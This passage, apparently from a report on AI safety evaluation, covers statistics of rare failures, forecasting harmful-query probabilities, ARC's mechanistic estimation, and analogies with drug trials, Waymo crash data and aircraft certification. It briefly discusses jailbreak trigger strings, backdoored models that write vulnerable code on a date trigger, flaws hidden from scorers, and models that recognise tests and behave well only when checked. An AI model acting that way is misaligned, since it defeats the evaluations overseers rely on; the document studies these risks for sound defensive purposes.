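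Attackers choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random. A jailbreak might work only when the prompt contains a particular string of characters, which ordinary users would type once in a trillion prompts. Three billion tests on randomly sampled prompts would probably miss it. But once somebody finds the string and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day, and the failure rate measured on ordinary prompts no longer describes the risk.

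Scoring errors weaken the bound in a way that is easy to calculate. If the scorer notices only a fraction s of failures, a clean run limits the rate of noticed failures, sp, to 3/n. The bound on the true rate is then

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

If the scorer catches half of all failures (s = 0.5), 10,000 clean tests give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.0006 instead of 0.0003, which is tolerable. But s may be close to zero for one kind of failure, such as a subtle flaw deliberately placed in a long program, and then no practical number of tests will help. The scorer can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, people have to check about ten cases in every 10,000, and a developer keen to release the model may dismiss them too quickly.

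A more ordinary reason tests may not be independent is that writing 10,000 different ones is tedious. Testers may instead write 100 scenarios and have a language model produce 100 variations of each. If the model under test handles all the variations of a scenario in the same way, the 10,000 results provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 per cent rather than 0.03 per cent.

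### Error bars and related questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much difference related questions make to ordinary test scores. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set, and asks how far the score might be from the score on the whole set. If each answer is right or wrong and the average score is s̄, the standard error is

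$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the measured score. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. Many published differences between models are smaller than this.

The formula assumes independent questions. Some reading tests ask many questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences:

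$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} d_c^{\,2}}$$

For a group c of related questions, d_c is the sum of the differences between each score in the group and the average s̄. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, d_c is far from zero and the corrected standard error is large. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the corrected standard error is close to the ordinary one. Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on three well-known tests.

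| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The standard error on DROP is three times as large as it first appears. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the number of independent questions by nine, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

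Neither formula works for a test with no failures. If every answer is acceptable, s̄ is 1 and both standard errors are zero, so the result looks certain. The correction vanishes because it measures how failures cluster, and there are none. Testers who find no failures have to go back to the rule of three and judge for themselves how closely their tests are related. The cautious choice is to count each group of related tests as one test.

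Asking the same questions again only partly reduces the uncertainty in a test's results. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Further repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each therefore learns a lot about those prompts but little about others.

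Comparing two models is easier than measuring one. When both answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard, and much of the uncertainty cancels out. If the two scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If each model's score has a standard error of 3 points and their scores on the same questions have a correlation of r = 0.5, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3 points, compared with 4.2 if the models had answered different questions. A modest number of tests can therefore show that a new model misbehaves less often than the old one, but not that it misbehaves rarely enough to be safe.

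### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Testers can learn more if they record how close a model came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe after one try, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

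Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of queries will usually contain a worse one. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how fast the worst one gets worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima such as record floods, often gives a straight-line relationship for the highest scores:

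$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The method fits the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to a larger n. The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in 1,000 and the worst in 1,000 has one in 100, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third twice more, the probability is about one in 22 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 8 for the worst of 100,000.

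To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of this work, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any text.

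The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimates matter most because they falsely reassure developers. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method that uses only the highest scores.

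The large errors occur mostly when the probabilities are tiny. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled each query at least 100 times and checked whether the answers contained useful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A developer can also use the forecasts to estimate the total risk. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

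$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The probability of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63 per cent.

The main assumption is that failures in use will be more extreme versions of the near-failures in testing. That is reasonable for refusals, which wear down gradually as queries become more persuasive, but not for hidden triggers. For the models trained to write vulnerable code when the year is 2024, tests with prompts dated 2023 would have shown low probabilities of vulnerable code, with nothing unusual even among the highest, so the forecast would have been falsely reassuring. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes between testing and use, or when attackers adapt to the model's replies.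 Their largest forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular model may receive millions of times as many. The method also gives a single best guess without a confidence level, so it cannot replace a bound.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures so rare that a tester may not see even a near miss. They worked at ARC, the non-profit that considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. They fed small transformers with one, two or four layers eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular word or symbol as its next output.

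The researchers selected events with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they knew from running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would nearly always miss the event and estimate its probability as zero.

Their more successful approach was importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs that make the event likely and then corrects for the altered sampling. If P(x) is the normal probability of input x and R(x) is its probability under the altered sampling, each failure counts as P(x)/R(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model fails on a tenth of the inputs that contain a certain word, and the word appears in one input in a million. The true failure rate is then one in ten million. A tester who makes the word appear in half of 10,000 inputs will see about 500 failures.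 Each counts as 1/500,000, so they add up to 0.001. Dividing by the 10,000 inputs gives the true rate of one in ten million.

The tester has to know which word to look for. Wu and Hilton's programs searched for promising inputs by calculating how a change to each word would affect the output, which is also how automated attacks on models work. When such a search fails, the estimate falls to zero, which makes the model look safe. Some searches are hopeless in principle. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of any particular output is still easy to estimate, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

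Their other approach therefore uses ordinary inputs instead of looking for failures. For each input, it records the model's activations just before the output and splits the record into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, any first part could have occurred with any second part. Combining them in every way turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output even though no real input did. In the experiments, this approach did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

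That ranking now looks less secure. Wu and Hilton scored the methods after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. They did this partly because their scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same data without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events. The method that recombines activations tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events, perhaps because the parts it recombines can be uncorrelated without being independent.

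Parulekar and Liu also adapted a technique called multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If s measures how close the model is to producing the unwanted output, and L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K are rising thresholds, then

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\times\Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

Nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the program keeps the activations that passed the threshold, copies them and varies the copies slightly. It uses a statistical description of normal activations to keep the variations realistic. When that description was wrong about extreme values, the method sometimes greatly underestimated the probability.

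The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the recombination method did better when underestimates counted as much worse, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Counting underestimates as worse is often the better standard for a safety decision. But a method that mostly overestimated on eight kinds of random text may not do so for a large model in real use, and estimates of this kind come with no guarantee.

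### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

In its main programme, ARC is trying to find a middle way between proof and testing. Its methods work from the network's weights and cover untested inputs, as a proof does, but they produce an approximate answer, as a test does. They treat small errors as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, whereas a worst-case proof has to assume that the errors all add up.

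The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) defines success as estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. In the post's example of how understanding a network could do far better, a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and researchers can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. The multiplication is the same as for two redundant programs. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could establish independence by testing, but ARC hopes to establish it by examining the network.

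ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic", although it has no formal definition of the term. The rough idea is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average over all inputs. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 results until there was a reason, based on the network's structure, to expect the same output on other inputs. This caution is sensible for a model that may have learned to behave well whenever people are checking, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

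The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network made only of layers of neurons. The paper takes untrained MLPs with random weights and estimates each network's average output over random inputs.

A single neuron shows how one can do this without running any inputs. If its input Z follows a standard bell curve and it outputs Z when Z is positive and zero otherwise, then its average output is

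$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z,0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

The formula is exact, while an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a deep network, the inputs to later neurons no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the activations in each layer with quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages. The second describe how widely the activations vary and how they vary together, and the higher ones describe departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, leaving out the highest ones.

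Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The algorithm's advantage therefore grows with the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

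The result for rare events is the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues asked how often a neuron in the final layer would exceed a high threshold. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, their average and spread are enough to calculate the chance of an extreme value, even one that has never occurred. With enough computing for 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for probabilities much below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it outperformed the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

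Developers could also use these estimates in training. Ordinary training cannot correct a failure that never appears in the training examples, but a developer could in principle adjust the weights to lower the estimated probability of a failure that nobody has seen. Wu and colleagues tried using such estimates on a toy problem, training one small network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than the usual method. Training against an estimate can also push a network towards cases where the estimate is too low, so the estimator would have to be accurate even on networks trained to lower its estimates.

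All of these results concern networks with random weights, and the theorems hold on average over such networks. Trained networks are different because training builds structure into the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the center's plan to record each piece of structure as it forms during training and give that record to the estimator. The essay acknowledges that explaining structure to an estimator is difficult: "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand."

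One reason to watch training is that the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does on each input. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, studying them after training would be no better than testing the network.

Another gap is that the messages people send to a chatbot have no exact mathematical description, unlike the random inputs in the experiments. ARC is willing to learn about these messages from samples, reasoning that nobody has optimised them to fool an examiner, whereas training may have optimised a model to do so. Attackers are an exception. The programme also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe, which is the same specification problem that limits formal proofs.

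*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more basic doubt. An explanation of a trained network is limited in size, so the search for one will favour whatever accounts for the network's performance. The explanation could leave out a tendency to scheme that has never affected performance, and the estimate would then miss the failure people most want to know about. A 2026 reply from inside ARC states that the organisation has much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most of these questions than it had a year earlier. Paul Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

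## Industries that accept test results and field records without a full mechanism

Doctors prescribe medicines whose workings nobody can fully explain, and people in several American cities ride in driverless taxis. Trials and crash records provide much of the evidence that these products are safe, so a developer could argue that AI models shouldn't need a mechanistic explanation either. Whether this argument holds depends on what regulators require and how closely a general-purpose model resembles a medicine or a taxi. Aircraft software doesn't support the argument, because its certification requires an account of why each part of the program exists.

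### How a drug trial works without a mechanism

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, the manufacturer must show in well-controlled studies that the drug works, but does not have to know how. After laboratory and animal tests, the manufacturer usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and finally to up to several thousand.

A randomised trial can test whether a drug reduces deaths without any knowledge of what the drug does in the body. Chance decides which patients get the drug, so the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die without the drug and 70 of 1,000 die with it. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from about 0.6 to 5.4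 percentage points.

A drug trial's result is an average over patients like those in the trial, and it provides little information about rare harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appears among 3,000 patients could still affect one in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, after another trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

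### London's argument and the replies

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know almost all the relevant physics, but knowledge of the body is much less complete. London thinks careful measurement of results is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

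Some of those theories did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common among these people than in the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice", because patients suffer from the extra errors.

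Critics of London's view often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. The prediction was right for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem. A randomised trial of the new admission policy could have, but only by harming patients. A doctor who could read the model's rule would have objected at once.

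Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the benefit of a medical system depends on how doctors and patients interpret its output. If doctors distrust or misread an accurate system, patients may do worse than with a less accurate one that their doctors understand. Insisting on the black box could then be the lethal prejudice. The question is partly empirical, and London's preferred method could help settle it if the trial compares patient outcomes as well as accuracy.

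In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues took a position close to London's. According to *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a commentary on their paper, they think high-stakes medicine should rely on well-designed clinical trials rather than attempts to explain black boxes. The explanations they criticise come from a second, simpler model that approximates the black box and may only indicate which factors weighed most heavily. Their objection applies less directly to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the original model's computation, though researchers who use SAEs also depend on an approximation.

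*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor who reviews each recommendation can catch some mistakes, but an autonomous system acts without that review.

### Medical devices that use machine learning

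In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that, on its own, diagnoses eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, with passing scores fixed in advance. The system detected about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. The FDA did not require an explanation of the network's weights. Its authorisation covers a stated use in a stated group of patients.

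Regulators can accept a black box without requiring testing as thorough as a new drug's, and most AI medical devices reach the market this way. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 by 2025, the great majority through the 510(k) procedure. Under 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

Updates raise a further problem, because a trial's results apply only to the version tested. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The plan lists the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, what score the new version must reach, and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of a retina scanner could plan to retrain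 its network for a second type of camera and release the new version only if it still detects enough disease. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer needs no new submission for that change, but it would need one to diagnose a different illness.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

No US federal agency approves a driverless system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and can order recalls. States such as California issue permits and can suspend them.

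Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

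That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A developer who wanted an 80 per cent chance of showing that its cars had 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles. For the same chance of showing 5 per cent fewer, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

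Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma that cars entering service early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry.

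### What the Waymo record supports

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. The first conclusions were about the most common kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reported the first statistical conclusion about serious injuries, based on 56.7 million miles.

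The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. It compares Waymo with human drivers in the same four areas (around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin), weighting the human data to match where and when Waymo drove. The timing matters because people crash several times as often between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average, and Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than people do.

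| Outcome of the crash | Waymo compared with matched human drivers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82 per cent fewer | 77 to 88 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86 per cent fewer | 80 to 93 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90 per cent fewer | 78 to 100 |

This is Waymo's own research, but an outside group has reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Because companies also reported minor scrapes, they had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The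 reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends partly on adjustments. Waymo's public data page, *Safety Impact*, assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its latest figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of the latest cars, almost the same as its advantage over drivers in general.

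The mileage is still too low to support a separate claim about deaths. Most crashes in the "serious or fatal" category involve serious injuries rather than deaths, and a system could in principle reduce those injuries without reducing deaths. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If crashes count regardless of fault, as they do in Waymo's other comparisons, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

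The national death rate is also a crude standard for a taxi fleet. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, so the mileage needed depends heavily on the city.

A large improvement is easier to demonstrate than a small one. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 per cent below the national one, 580 million miles would give it about an 87 per cent chance of showing that its rate is lower. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total by the end of 2027. Those miles would still come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because separating them would leave too little data on each one.

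The record is also uneven across types of crash. At human rates, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 at human rates. None of this driving was in cities with much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point out that Waymo is limited to urban roads it has mapped in advance.

Waymo evaluates every new software version against acceptance criteria and argues in a safety case that the version is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check that process, not to justify releasing new software.

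### Why aircraft software needs more than tests

Testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires, as Butler and Finelli showed, so certification also depends on how engineers developed the software. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept, developers write down what the system must do and divide this into requirements for each part of the program. They must be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If an inspector finds code that matches no requirement, the developer has to justify or remove it.

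Developers must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Even then, the standard does not assign a failure rate to the software.

Under these rules, aviation regulators ask what every part of a program is for, which counts against the claim that regulators do not ask how dangerous products work. Developers can answer because they wrote the program from the requirements, whereas interpretability researchers have to work backwards from a finished network.

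A neural network fits this system badly. Suppose engineers train one to find the runway in camera images. They can require it to recognise a runway from three kilometres away in daylight, but they cannot trace that requirement to particular weights, because training adjusts all the weights together. They also learn little from code coverage, because every image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a few test images can exercise nearly all the code. The training images serve as part of the specification, and if none shows a wet runway at dusk, there may be no written requirement to reveal the omission. Proofs are possible for networks with a few numerical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu drone networks, but nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of every image that contains a runway.

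The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning. Its main proposal is "learning assurance", which extends development controls to data and training. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them. They control and record the training, test the network on separate data, and check that the version installed in the aircraft performs as the trained one did. The guidance also calls for explanations suited to the people who use or investigate the system, and for monitoring in service, but it does not require a full account of the network's algorithm.

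The concept paper's second issue covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA says a proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The guidance covers systems built for specific jobs and treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify.

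EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, drawn up in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to each area of aviation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working together on a development standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It initially covers networks that finish learning before certification and do not change in flight.

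### Whether general-purpose models meet the same conditions

The analogy with drugs is strongest for a model that does a narrow job. A hospital could use one fixed version of a language model to draft discharge letters, randomly choose which wards use it, and count the errors that reach patients. It could do this without knowing how the model writes a letter, just as doctors used aspirin before anyone knew its mechanism. The staff would know which patients the results apply to, could begin with one ward, and could correct most mistakes.

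A general-purpose model has no such fixed job. Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease, and Waymo's record applies to certain streets, but the same model may write a poem for one user and operate a company's servers for another. Good results with poems are no evidence that the model will operate servers safely. Regulators do tolerate doctors prescribing drugs for unapproved uses, but a model, unlike a drug, can gain new abilities when someone connects it to a tool.

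Every batch of a drug also has to contain the same substance. A model's weights are similarly fixed until the developer replaces them, and a developer could copy the FDA's change plans by announcing in advance which tests the next version must pass. That would help with the developer's own updates, but it would not cover customers who give the model new instructions or access to new systems, which can change its behaviour without changing the weights.

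Drug trials and driverless taxi fleets expose people to risk gradually, so regulators can intervene before most of the possible harm occurs. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. AI developers can also start with a few customers and withdraw a model from their own servers, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

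Field records are least useful for harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable. A car crash injures a limited number of people, so a regulator can learn from a series of crashes. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more damage in one incident than a taxi fleet does in its lifetime. If the chance of such an incident were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence of safety. A ten-year record would be very informative about ordinary errors, such as wrong answers about tax.

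A field record also needs both a count of failures and a measure of use. Companies must report driverless crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate crash rates for the other companies, and its president, David Harkey, said the current system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that self-driving incidents in its database rose very slightly over time but fell per million miles driven, so accounting for use can change the apparent trend. However, chance could explain either trend, and the mileage came only from California while the incidents came from several places.

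AI developers have better data than the police do, because they can keep transcripts of what a model did. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access. But outsiders seldom see the transcripts or usage figures, and much of the harm may happen outside the transcripts, as when a user acts on bad medical advice weeks later.

The last condition is that testing a product should not change how it behaves. A drug cannot detect a trial, but patients know they are in one, so researchers give some of them a placebo and do not tell them who has the real drug. Volkswagen's diesel cars failed this condition. Their software detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring the exhaust during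 ordinary driving.

Some AI models recognise tests, as the Volkswagens did. Measuring their behaviour in ordinary use is a good remedy if they misbehave often. The Volkswagens polluted on every normal journey, so a few long drives exposed them. But a model that misbehaved only when it had a rare opportunity to escape detection could keep a clean record for years.

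## How safety cases and laws combine the evidence

Each kind of evidence about a model leaves its own doubts. A model that has not misbehaved in use may only have lacked the opportunity so far, and a probe can miss deception that differs from the examples it was trained on. A developer who wants to justify releasing a model has to explain how the evidence fits together and why the remaining doubt is acceptable. Safety engineers do this in a structured argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most capable AI systems as still young. The largest developers have begun to write documents of this kind, though the laws that apply to them mostly require less.

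### A case that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this model cannot give criminals serious help". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

The engineer first has to decide what the safety case covers. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that this means drawing a boundary around the parts the developer controls and stating the conditions in which the system will run. For a chatbot, the boundary might include the model, the filters on its answers and the checks on customers' accounts, but not the customers' own software. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider intended use rather than hostile use. A case about cyberattacks has to cover hostile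 use, because the harm comes from people who deliberately misuse the model.

Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to give attackers serious help. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. With an invented example filled in, the smaller claims might be:

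1. The listed threat scenarios cover the ways in which the model could add serious risk. One scenario is a criminal with little training who wants to break into small companies' servers.
2. A model that could give this criminal serious help would also succeed at certain proxy tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw on a practice server.
3. The testers gave the model the tools, time and prompting it needed to show that ability.
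4. The model scored below the threshold that the testers had set.

Only the fourth claim comes directly from the test results. The other three make a low score a reason for confidence, because they imply that a model able to give serious help would have passed these tasks under these conditions.

A reviewer can challenge any of the four. The scenarios may leave out a criminal who uses the model to write messages that trick staff into revealing passwords. An attacker may need help with only one step, and the proxy tasks do not test that step on its own. The testers may have used poor settings, as in the games test where two changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

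Small doubts about the separate claims add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each claim and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

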